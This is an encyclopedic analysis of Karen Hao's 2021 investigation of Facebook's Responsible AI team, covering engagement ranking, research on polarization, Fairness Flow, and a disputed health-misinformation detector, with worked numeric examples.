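# Karen Hao's 2021 investigation of Facebook's Responsible AI team

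## The article, its subject and how it was reported

Facebook's Responsible AI team was a group of researchers and engineers who worked on harm that the company's own algorithms might cause. On 11 March 2021, the magazine MIT Technology Review published *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation of the team by the journalist Karen Hao, written as a profile of its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Hao (2021) argued that the team concentrated on AI bias, meaning algorithms that treat some groups of people worse than others, because progress on bias helped Facebook avoid regulation and so protected its growth. Hao concluded that this work, whatever its merits, was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and political polarization.

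It is fairly easy to establish what the team worked on, much of which Facebook's own staff confirmed, but harder to establish why the company chose that work. Hao inferred the company's motive, and Facebook rejects her inference. A spokesperson told her that the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

### How the story came about

In spring 2020 Ari Entin, Facebook's communications director for AI, emailed Hao to propose a deeper look at the company's AI work. Hao spoke to several of its AI leaders and chose to focus on Quiñonero, and Entin agreed. A year earlier Facebook had given the New York Times a series of interviews with Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, and the newspaper had printed a sympathetic profile of an executive struggling to filter out falsehoods and hate speech. Hao took Entin's email as an invitation to write something similar.

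Hao said in a podcast interview, Factually's *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), that the reporting lasted nine months. Hao regularly spoke with Quiñonero by video while Entin watched on the same call. Hao wanted to know what the team was doing about lies and hate speech on the platform. Hao writes that Facebook's side dropped or redirected each request to discuss this and would talk only about the plan for AI bias. The standard example of such bias was an algorithm that shows certain job or housing ads to white users but not to minorities.

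Only Hao has described these calls, but Facebook's other conduct is consistent with her account. The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021) quotes a tweet in which Hao said that Facebook had given her an early draft of a research paper on fairness, wanted it in the story, and timed the paper's release to match the article's. The company seems to have expected a piece about bias until the day the article came out.

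It took Hao about eight months to see that the story was what the team did not do. Hao told Factually that an absence is hard to spot. An ordinary person would assume that a Responsible AI team at Facebook worked on misinformation, but nothing in the team's descriptions of its work matched that assumption. Hao also conceded in the interview that Facebook had never really said this team was working on misinformation, only that it was building AI to address the problem, without specifying who was doing so.

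That concession weakens one version of the charge, since it is hard to fault a team for not doing work it wasn't assigned. But Hao mostly criticizes the people who set the team's scope. Facebook created the original group while critics were attacking the company's algorithms for spreading fake news, and gave it a brief broad enough to cover that problem. Hao later insisted that the article was not an attack on the staff, whom Hao considered well-meaning but constrained.

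Besides Quiñonero, Hao interviewed Schroepfer, other executives, current and former employees, and outside experts. Facebook did not grant an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. Many of those who did talk asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. The evidence therefore varies a good deal in kind:

- Krishna Gade, who managed the news feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018, spoke on the record about how Facebook tests new models.
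- Former researchers whom Hao does not name are the sources for some of the gravest allegations, including that colleagues blocked a detector of medical misinformation.
- Internal Facebook documents on extremist groups and polarization reached the article second-hand, through the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had reviewed them.
- The Responsible AI team itself sent Hao documentation of its work, as Hao told Hickey, in *Numlock Sunday*, a newsletter interview.

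The magazine has since corrected two points in the article. It changed the date on which a manager joined and, more substantially, a line suggesting that Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global policy, used Fairness Flow, the company's internal tool for comparing how a model performs for different groups. Kaplan had not used it, although members of his team had invoked the idea of fairness to get misinformation models changed. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, alleged further factual errors. VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor reviewed these claims and found no error, and that Schroepfer called the core narrative incorrect without disputing the reported facts. Their review was not independent, but Facebook had good reason to identify any false facts it knew of.

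### What the models do

Hao's argument depends on the difference between two kinds of machine-learning model that Facebook runs. Engineers write the rules of a traditional algorithm by hand. A machine-learning algorithm instead "trains" on past data and learns the correlations in it, and the trained result, called a model, then makes decisions about new cases. In Hao's example, an algorithm trained on records of who clicked which ad might learn that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, and the resulting model will show more of those ads to women. Facebook's data allowed much finer categories, such as women aged 25 to 34 who had liked pages about yoga. Finer categories made a click more likely, which is what advertisers were paying for.

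A ranking model applies the same idea to the order in which things appear. If it predicts that a user likes dogs, friends' posts about dogs move up that user's news feed, the main stream of posts on Facebook. Quiñonero described the arithmetic in Gradient Dissent's *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, a podcast interview from his time at Responsible AI. When he joined the company, separate models estimated the probability that a user would click on a post, comment on it or share it. Facebook gave each kind of action a value and combined the results into one score. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

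score = a × P(click) + b × P(comment) + c × P(share)

In an invented example, a click is worth 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. A pleasant holiday photo with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance each of a comment and a share scores 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.45. A provocative post with a 20% chance of a click, a 6% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a share scores 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.80, so it ranks first. The formula has no term for whether the post is true or whether the comments under it are friendly.

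Facebook uses the word "engagement" for any measured use of the platform, including clicks, comments, shares and just looking at a post. One of the many metrics the company has used to track it, L6/7, was the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

A content-moderation model, by contrast, identifies posts that Facebook may want to remove, label or show to fewer people. Quiñonero gave an example, again on Gradient Dissent, from an Indian general election with almost a billion eligible voters. Facebook could not hire enough people to review everything, so it used models it called civic classifiers to separate posts about political or social questions from other posts, such as pictures of cats. It sent the political ones to human reviewers first.

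The example also shows how the team thought. The interviewer had asked Quiñonero for a real decision in which his expertise had guided Facebook. He chose a case about election misinformation, but the problem he described was bias. If the classifier worked well only in Hindi, speakers of other languages would get less protection, so the team compared its errors across languages and regions. This check was sensible, but it improves only the reviewers' queue and doesn't change how posts are ranked.

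Facebook had people building moderation models, and Hao told Factually that the company's applied research team was working on catching misinformation. In the article, she criticizes the ranking models, which keep promoting whatever the moderation models miss.

### From ad clicks to FBLearner Flow

Quiñonero was an obvious person to ask about ranking because he had spent years helping to spread the technique. At Microsoft he worked on predicting clicks for the search engine Bing. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) described a Bing algorithm that takes a list of input features and returns the probability of a click. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each feature's weight and revises that range as new data arrive.

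Quiñonero joined Facebook's advertising team in mid-2012, around the time the company went public. He told Gradient Dissent that revenue was flat and that better click prediction was one of the main ways to raise it. The team's existing model was serviceable. It combined a large set of decision trees, retrained every few weeks, with a simpler statistical model that took the trees' output and updated continuously. A neural network would probably have done better, but Quiñonero decided that delay was the worse problem, since a new model took six weeks to two months to go from idea to use. He set a goal of shipping new models every week and warned his manager that work would slow further before it sped up. Hao reports that within a year, the team could build, train and test a model in one week.

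In summer 2013, Quiñonero's group began working with the team that ranked the news feed. Hao presents this as the moment when advertising methods were applied to posts, which is slightly too simple. By Quiñonero's account, the news feed already ranked posts by predicted clicks, comments and shares when he arrived. Schroepfer told Higginbotham (2016), in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, that Facebook had first tried machine learning on the feed in 2006. The article's subheading gives Quiñonero too much credit, or blame, by calling him the man who built the company's algorithms. He mainly contributed speed and tools that other teams could use.

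Those tools spread further once he led Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI research into Facebook's products. Hao dates his promotion to about March 2014, but Higginbotham, writing much closer to the events, says Facebook formed the group in September 2015. For a couple of years his desk was a few steps from Zuckerberg's.

The group ran FBLearner Flow, an internal platform on which engineers with little experience of AI could train a model and put it into use within days. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, a company post from May 2016, reported that more than a quarter of its engineers used the platform, that they had trained over a million models, and that the prediction service made more than six million predictions a second. The platform was designed to let teams reuse each other's work. Quiñonero said, for example, that an Instagram team assigned to rank a feed that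 had always been chronological could open Facebook's news feed ranking system and copy its features, models and training schedule.

Engineers trained moderation models on the same platform, so its ease of use served both purposes. But that ease of use also meant that Facebook had thousands of models running at once by 2018, so anyone who wanted to study their effects on society was starting late. Facebook's engineers judged new models largely by their effect on engagement.

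### The Society and AI Lab

In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook to try to influence their votes. Schroepfer responded by asking Quiñonero to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society, a directive Hao calls "a little vague". The group began in April and named itself the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL. Quiñonero had considered what staying at Facebook would mean for his integrity. He told Hao he stayed because he thought he could do more good by helping to turn the company around than by leaving.

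SAIL began with five members from different parts of the company. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of the tool that became Fairness Flow. Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported that Kloumann presented it at Facebook's developer conference on 2 May 2018, weeks after the group began. Facebook first tested the tool on the algorithm that matched job seekers with employers. The test compared the quality of recommendations for men and women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook did not disclose whether it had found any bias.

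SAIL's work on bias was under way and public months before the Republican political pressure that Hao holds responsible for the team's direction. That pressure therefore cannot explain why SAIL took up bias, though it may explain why work on bias displaced nearly everything else.

A former leader in Facebook's AI organization, whom Hao does not name, attended some early meetings and recalled another proposal, meant to reduce polarization. A model would identify comments that expressed extreme views, and Facebook would hide them by default rather than delete them, so that fewer people saw them. Users could still choose to reveal them. The members also discussed SAIL's future. It would begin by writing guidelines for the product teams, and they hoped it would grow into a central hub that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke the guidelines.

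SAIL never came close to becoming that kind of hub, which would have had real power over the ranking models. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to win support or money for work that did not directly help Facebook grow, and some of SAIL's proposals would have worked against growth. The group received few resources and never carried out many of its ideas. After Quiñonero met with Zuckerberg in September 2018, the group got a bigger budget and a bigger team, and AI bias became its top priority.

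In 2020 SAIL merged with a team working on data privacy, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI. Hao told Factually that the team worked on fairness, transparency and privacy. Facebook's own description, from the same month as Hao's article, is fairly similar. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, Kloumann and Tannen (2021) describe the team almost entirely through Fairness Flow and its uses. They mention misinformation once, near the end, in a list of things that AI systems might affect.

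## Ranking posts for engagement, and the evidence on polarization

Hao's case against Facebook's ranking models makes three claims: that ranking for engagement promotes divisive posts, that it makes people's attitudes more polarized, and that Facebook knew. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could promote divisive posts without changing its readers' opinions, and Facebook could have known about the first effect without knowing about the second.

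### The launch rule

Hao's description of how Facebook launches a model relies largely on Krishna Gade, the former news feed manager, and covers ranking models and content-moderation models alike:

1. A team trains a new model on FBLearner Flow.
2. The team tries it on a small share of users and measures the change in likes, comments, shares and other engagement metrics.
3. If engagement falls too much, the team discards the model.
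4. Otherwise the team deploys the model and keeps monitoring it. Gade wrote on Twitter that his engineers got alerts every few days when likes or comments were down. They then looked for the cause and decided whether any model needed retraining.

This process can promote angry posts even if nobody intends it to. Suppose engineers test two ranking models, and one is slightly better at spotting posts that will start an argument. It ranks those posts higher, users write more comments, and it wins the test. If another team tests a moderation model that demotes false posts, and people were commenting on those posts, comments fall. The model may then fail at step 3 even though it works as intended. The effect of any one decision can be tiny, but these effects can compound. If, hypothetically, 200 launches in a row each raised the share of provocative posts in the feed by half a percent of its current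 level, that share would end up about 2.7 times as large.

Hao doesn't say how big a drop counted as "too much", and a lenient threshold would let many useful moderation models through. Gade left the job in 2018, but Hao writes that the process was still the same in 2021. Meta (2023), Facebook's parent company, described a broader test in written answers to senators. It said that teams also had goals for safety and for the amount of objectionable content, and that many changes went through an "Integrity Review" before launch. A senator had also asked for a list of the metrics that determined the news feed team's pay, but Meta did not supply one.

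### What Facebook's own researchers found

Hao cites a 2016 presentation in which Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Hao took the figure from a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). The article adds that Lee was studying large political groups in Germany, and that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of them. Hao doesn't mention Germany, though other employees told the Journal that the problem was not unique to that country.

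The 64% figure is good evidence that Facebook's tools helped extremist groups grow, but weaker evidence that the tools favored them over other groups. Judging that would require knowing what share of joins to ordinary groups also came from recommendations, which neither article reports. People who accepted a recommendation may also have already held extreme views.

Facebook told the Journal that it had learned a lot since 2016, but a departing employee wrote in an August 2020 note, quoted by BuzzFeed News, that staff had known "for over a year" that recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy groups. Facebook stopped recommending political groups in the United States that October, as a temporary measure. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the Journal's Horwitz reported that the company had dropped its plans to resume those recommendations.

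Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, championed a task force called Common Ground that worked on polarization in 2017 and 2018. One proposal would have let the moderators of a parenting group move a fight about vaccination into a temporary subgroup. Another would have recommended a wider range of groups than people normally came across. In a mid-2018 document, the team called some of its own ideas "antigrowth" and warned that they might lower engagement. Hao puts this a little more strongly, writing that reducing polarization *would* lower engagement and that the task force had found a correlation between the two. Horwitz and Seetharaman write "might", and say only that Facebook found "in some cases" that its platform aggravated polarization. They do quote a blunter slide from a 2018 presentation to executives: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."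 Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals, and the team disbanded.

A separate proposal, called Sparing Sharing, sought to change the ranking formula to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Facebook's metrics counted every like, comment and share, so a user who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the algorithms than one who interacted with 15. Hyperactive users were much more partisan than average, and some were on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed's integrity team, backed the proposal, but Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, and other executives objected. According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg approved the change with its weight cut by 80% and asked staff not to bring him something like that again.

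Hao adds the account of an unnamed former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018. He said his team ran "study after study" and kept finding that models that maximize engagement increase polarization. The team could track how strongly users agreed or disagreed on an issue, what they engaged with, and how their positions then changed. Whatever the issue, he said, the models learned to feed people more and more extreme views. This is the article's most direct testimony that ranking changes attitudes, but it is hard to assess because Hao reports no sample sizes, effect sizes or comparison groups. Without a comparison group, such studies could not separate the effect of the feed from that of the news, or from people looking for stronger material as their views hardened on their own.

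The same researcher said his team had found that users who posted or engaged with melancholy content, a possible sign of depression, could easily spiral into ever more negative material. The team proposed that the ranking models stop maximizing engagement alone for these users. He recalled a lot of hesitation among leaders over anything that reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesperson told Hao that she could find no documentation for the proposal, so this account rests on one anonymous source.

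Hao contrasts it with a project that leaders pushed hard, a model to flag people who might be about to livestream their suicide. That model required no change to ranking, and the researcher called it "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disputed this. In a public note from November 2018, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg had written that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year. Hao points out that Facebook does not release data on how many of its alerts involved real emergencies.

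Myanmar is the most serious example in the article. False stories and hate speech about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread on Facebook there and, in Hao's words, escalated a religious conflict into "a full-blown genocide". Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this use of its platform, but the admission was mostly about moderation. In his note, Zuckerberg conceded that the company had been "too slow". In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's systems and staff proactively found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, a share that rose to 63% by the third quarter of 2018. In tweets collected by The Next Web, LeCun similarly described how Facebook hired Burmese-speaking moderators and then struggled to build detectors with little data. None of this evidence shows how much the ranking models contributed.

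### Zuckerberg's two charts

The November 2018 note also contains Facebook's clearest statement about ranking. It deals with borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules. In the first of two simplified charts, engagement rises as a post approaches the line between allowed and prohibited content. Zuckerberg wrote that this happened wherever the company drew the line, and even when people said afterwards that they did not like the post. Stricter rules would not help much, because other posts would then become the borderline ones.

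The second chart shows the remedy, in which distribution falls as a post nears the line. Facebook would train models to detect borderline content and show it to fewer people, which would also give people less reason to produce it. Zuckerberg wanted the same penalty in the systems that recommend groups and pages.

Hao takes the first chart as an admission that Facebook's algorithms reward inflammatory posts. Zuckerberg made a narrower claim in his text, blaming people's own taste for the sensational, which he also saw in cable news and tabloids. The two explanations are compatible. If people engage more with borderline posts, and models rank posts by predicted engagement, the models will promote borderline posts unless something stops them.

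How well the remedy works depends on the detector. Take the invented posts from the earlier ranking example, a provocative one that scored 0.80 and a holiday photo that scored 0.45, and suppose that Facebook applies this penalty:

adjusted score = score × (1 − 0.5 × P(borderline))

If the detector assigns a 90% probability that the provocative post is borderline, the post's score drops to 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 and the photo, which has no penalty, ranks first. If the post is of a new kind and the detector assigns a probability of only 10%, the score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and the post stays on top.

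This is roughly why Hao doubted that detection could keep up. A model that has learned to recognize Holocaust denial can't immediately recognize denial of the Rohingya genocide. It needs thousands of new examples, often millions, and users can meanwhile switch to euphemisms the model doesn't understand. LeCun replied that Facebook's newer multilingual systems needed much less training data. Hao's technical objection was reasonable in 2021, but advances in the technology have since made it a good deal weaker. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model to score political posts on eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitude, and the scores agreed closely with human judgment.

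At the time, though, Facebook's penalties had not removed the advantage. Hao cites a New York University study of partisan publishers' Facebook pages, which found that those regularly posting political misinformation got the most engagement before the 2020 election and the Capitol riot. Eager followers could explain some of that engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about ranking itself, because it compares Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The ranking algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

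On 25 March 2021, two weeks after Hao's article, Representative Debbie Dingell quoted the "study after study" passage to Zuckerberg at a congressional hearing. She asked him to say yes or no to whether he still maintained that posts more likely to break the rules get more engagement. According to the House transcript, Zuckerberg did not answer yes or no, but said that people do not want misinformation or divisive content. They might be more likely to click on it "in the short term", he said, but it was bad for the business, which he ran with a view to the next 10 or 20 years. This is close to what he wrote in 2018, so he did not really retract the chart. He may be right about the long term, but a launch test based on likes and comments mostly measures the short term.

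### Facebook's defense

Zuckerberg also told Dingell that Facebook had accepted a loss of about 50 million hours of viewing a day by showing fewer viral videos, which had "a meaningful impact on engagement". This is probably the best single fact against Hao's view that growth decides everything at Facebook, but it concerns viral video in general and is only weak evidence about political posts. Ending recommendations of political groups bears more directly on extremism, but Zuckerberg conceded that it probably would not reduce engagement much.

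Facebook gives more weight to a January 2018 ranking change it called "meaningful social interactions", which favored posts from friends, family and groups. In May 2020, the company replied to the Wall Street Journal with *Investments to Fight Polarization*, in which Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, listed this change first among Facebook's efforts against division because it put friends and family ahead of news. He also pointed to fact-checking, limits on recommendations and fewer clickbait headlines, and wrote that some of these steps had cost the company revenue.

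Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 suggest otherwise. The Journal used them to report that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change was making political and news content angrier because it heavily weighted comments and reshares. Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, prepared staff for such reports in an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. He defended the change as a product of research on well-being, but granted that it made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or old classmate with extreme views.

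The memo's main argument was that one company's ranking system cannot explain the polarization of a whole society. Polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and it fell in several countries where people use social media heavily. LeCun had made the same point against Hao's article, calling the rise "uniquely American" and blaming cable news and talk radio. Other countries have also seen long-term increases, so "uniquely" is an overstatement. The comparison shows that Facebook alone is not enough to polarize a country, but it doesn't rule out that Facebook contributes, because a different feed might have led to a smaller rise in the United States or a larger fall in the countries where polarization declined.

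Facebook made its fullest case in "What We Know About Polarization", a paper that it gave to employees in the same month as Hao's article and that BuzzFeed News obtained. Pratiti Raychoudhury, the vice president of research, wrote it with Cox, who had backed Common Ground four years earlier. They distinguished issue polarization, in which opinions on a topic move apart, from affective polarization, in which people come to dislike the other side, and considered the second more harmful. At the staff presentation, the company researcher Pablo Barberá argued that issue polarization can be healthy and had accompanied the extension of civil rights. Raychoudhury and Cox concluded that research could not clearly identify social media as "a root cause".

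Daniel Kreiss, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, told BuzzFeed that the paper was broadly in line with the academic literature but did not clear Facebook of contributing. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook called the paper "corporate gaslighting". It used none of Facebook's internal research, a serious omission given its title. It also argues against the claim that Facebook is the root cause of polarization, whereas Hao accused the company only of contributing to it.

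In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient findings, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem. This defends how Facebook used its research but does not dispute that it had the research. By November 2018 Facebook knew that engagement rises as posts get closer to breaking its rules, because its chief executive had published a chart showing this. It is less clear whether Facebook knew that its feed changed attitudes. Hao and the Journal offer slides and recollections on this point, and it is hard to tell from them what Facebook had established and what its staff only suspected.

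### Experiments on feeds and attitudes

Meta and outside academics ran the largest public tests on Facebook during the 2020 US election and published the results in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Some users got a chronological feed, some got a feed without reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. These are the strongest results against the anonymous researcher's claim, because they come from controlled experiments on Facebook itself.

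The timing of the experiments weakens their evidence. Clegg's memo describes emergency measures that Facebook used before and after Election Day. These "blunt instruments" included limits on the distribution of live videos about the election. People who kept the standard feed therefore saw an unusually restrained version of it, so comparing other participants with them may understate the effects of ordinary ranking. The participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiments began. If those feeds had already shaped their views, switching ranking off for a while might not reverse that.

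Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this second possibility on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithm engaged more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and followed more conservative activists. Users who switched it off hardly changed. Finding no effect from turning an algorithm off therefore doesn't rule out an effect from turning it on. However, they found no change in affective polarization, and they tested X's 2023 algorithm rather than Facebook's.

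Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of the feed more directly. In summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that, after three days of normal use, reordered their feeds for a week. For some users, it moved hostile partisan posts far down the feed, cutting exposure by 91% relative to the control group. These users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Among users who saw more hostile posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. The shifts are about as large as three years of change in American partisan feeling, though the margins of error around them extend almost to zero.

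This experiment supports the view that a feed can change attitudes, but makes it less clear how engagement ranking does so. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement ranking promotes political posts in general, including hostile ones. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that it favors hostile posts specifically, and the two findings are hard to reconcile.

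The experiment by Stray and colleagues came closest to testing what Common Ground had wanted. From September 2024 to February 2025 they tried five alternative rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. On average across the five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years at the long-term American rate. The broader index of affective polarization fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

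The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people chose to post, so a platform that ranked everyone's feed this way might see a larger effect. Time on X rose, while active use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, or about 22 seconds. Common Ground's warning that a less divisive feed might reduce engagement seems to have been correct for Facebook, though the loss looks small next to the 50 million hours of video.

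## Fairness, anti-conservative bias and the blocked health-misinformation detector

Besides worrying about engagement, some of the executives who resisted changes to ranking feared that the changes would hurt conservatives more than liberals. Hao argues that in autumn 2018 the same fear determined what Quiñonero's group would work on.

### The September 2018 meeting

On 29 August 2018, ahead of the US midterm elections, Donald Trump posted a complaint about Google with the hashtag #StopTheBias, which spread quickly. Republican leaders were also accusing Facebook and Twitter of suppressing conservatives. They claimed in particular that moderators enforced the rules more harshly against conservatives than against liberals.

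Three weeks later, on 20 September, Zuckerberg met with Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL began. As Hao describes it, Zuckerberg wanted to know everything Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to get rid of it in content-moderation models. After the meeting, bias was Quiñonero's top priority, and he had more money and staff. Rachad Alao, the engineering director of Responsible AI, told Hao that leaders had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work. Alao joined in April 2019, so he has first-hand knowledge only of the pressure that followed the meeting.

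Hao infers the motives largely from this sequence. She writes that the Republican campaign threatened Facebook's growth because it could alienate conservative users or lead to regulation by a Republican-led government. She adds that Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon, so the company needed to make progress on bias anyway. Facebook denies that it did this work to protect growth or because it expected regulation. Schroepfer's prediction casts some doubt on the denial about regulation, although a company can expect a law and still act for other reasons.

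Facebook also had a legal reason to care about discrimination before Trump's post. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against the company on 13 August 2018. HUD (2018) alleged that Facebook let landlords and home sellers show ads only to men or only to women, exclude people interested in an "assistance dog", or draw a red line around zip codes whose residents would not see the ad. Advertisers chose these options themselves, and Facebook could remove them without any research on AI.

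In March 2019 HUD (2019) went further, formally charging that Facebook's own machine-learning models could sort people by race or sex when predicting who would respond to an ad, even if the advertiser wanted a broad audience. Quiñonero's group studied this kind of AI bias. Meta settled the case in June 2022. According to the Justice Department, the company agreed to stop using one targeting tool for housing ads, to build a system that would reduce racial and other disparities in who saw them, and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law. Court oversight was to run through 27 June 2026.

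The new system has only partly worked. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that it reduced disparities but raised the price advertisers paid for each person they reached. The settlement's terms also allow Meta to close a gap without helping anyone find a home, by showing housing ads to fewer people overall.

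The housing case shows that work on bias addressed a real problem, and it gives Facebook a motive unrelated to conservatives. But by Hao's account Zuckerberg asked about moderation models rather than ads, which fits the Republican complaint better. Her inference is plausible, but it would be stronger if she had said who described the meeting to her.

### Fairness Flow and the equal-threshold test

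Engineers can use Fairness Flow to check, for example, whether a face detector misses people with darker skin more often or whether a speech recognizer makes more mistakes with some accents. Facebook (2021) explained that such checks are useful because a system can perform poorly for some groups even when it appears to perform well on average.

Whether a measured gap is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Fairness Flow came with four definitions, and Hao describes two. Engineers could require a speech recognizer to be equally accurate for every accent, or only to reach some minimum accuracy for each. A recognizer that gets 95% of words right in one accent and 90% in another would fail a test of equal accuracy but pass a minimum of 85%. Engineers had guidelines on which definition to use, but nobody enforced them. Product teams, including those running the news feed and the ad service,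 did not have to use Fairness Flow at all, and their pay still depended on engagement and growth.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, set out the test that the Responsible AI team preferred for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a post. Quiñonero and Kloumann were among the authors. Their test starts from the cost of mistakes. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case cost c. If there is a probability p that a case is real, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of c × p. Acting is cheaper whenever p is above this threshold:

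t = 1 / (1 + c)

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary cancer. A doctor decides that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving someone unnecessary chemotherapy, so c = 4 and t = 1/5, or 20%. The doctor should treat every patient whose risk is above 20%, whether male or female. Nine of 34 women and 7 of 32 men have the cancer. A larger share of the men's cancers occurs in patients who seemed at low risk, so the rule misses 3 of the 7 men (43%) and 2 of the 9 women (22%).

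Treating more men would not help them by the doctor's own valuation, even though the gap looks unfair to them. The next 12 men have a cancer risk of about 16%. Treating them would catch two cancers, preventing 8 units of harm, but would also give ten men chemotherapy they don't need, adding 10 units. Bakalar and colleagues therefore want the same threshold for both groups, rather than the same rate of missed cases. They would accept different thresholds if mistakes did more harm to one group, for instance if the cancer were more aggressive in women. But they want people to make that choice openly, with expert advice, rather than have it arise as a side effect of a statistical rule.

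To apply the test to a real model, the team estimates what share of the posts at the cut-off break the rules, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for every group. Bakalar and colleagues call this share the implied threshold. Few posts land exactly on the cut-off, so the team fits a line to the posts on either side, giving the nearest ones the most weight. If 50% of group A's posts at the cut-off are violations and 80% of group B's are, the system is stricter with group A, because it removes that group's posts on weaker evidence.

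It is not clear how widely Facebook applied any of this. The company had thousands of models, and in its post about the paper it wrote that the team had used these and other approaches on "an initial set" of AI systems.

### The dispute over the detector

Hao summarizes a case study on political misinformation from the Fairness Flow documentation. In it, the Responsible AI team wrote that a fair detector need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, "as judged by public consensus", the detector should flag a greater share of their posts, and the same goes for liberals.

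Joel Kaplan's policy team took the opposite view, and had started reviewing detectors before this guidance existed. After Republicans began to complain of bias in 2016, the team checked by hand how misinformation detectors affected different users. Each Facebook profile had about 200 "traits", such as political leaning and level of education, which users had supplied or models had estimated. The team used these traits to group users with largely conservative interests, such as people who engaged with conservative pages, then checked how a detector would affect their posts. If it affected conservatives more than liberals, the team stopped the launch and demanded a change.

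Hao learned about these analyses from a former researcher whose work went through them. The researcher described a medical misinformation detector that clearly reduced the audience of anti-vaccine campaigns. The policy team refused to let it launch until the researchers made it affect conservatives and liberals equally. A model altered in that way, the researcher said, "would have literally no impact on the actual problem". This is one anonymous person's account, and Hao gives no date for the episode or figures for the detector.

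An invented example shows what such a demand involves. Suppose that groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts, of which 500 are false in A and 100 are false in B. A detector catches 90% of the false posts in each group, and 90% of its flags are right. It therefore flags 500 posts in A, of which 450 are false, and 100 in B, of which 90 are false. The policy team's rule would require equal numbers of flags, and engineers could get there in two ways:

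| Approach | Flags in A | Flags in B | False posts caught, of 600 | True posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the detector alone | 500 | 100 | 540 | 60 |
| Cut A to 100 flags, at the same accuracy | 100 | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| Raise B to 500 flags | 500 | 500 | at most 550 | at least 450 |

Raising B's flags to 500 would make at least 400 of them wrong, because B has only 100 false posts. Cutting A's flags is less absurd, but it lets through two thirds of the false posts that the detector would otherwise have caught. The researcher's claim of "no impact" is too strong for these numbers, since the weakened detector still catches 180 false posts, but the claim would be nearly accurate if the groups differed more. With 500 false posts in A and only 10 in B, equal flagging would catch about 18 of the 510 false posts.

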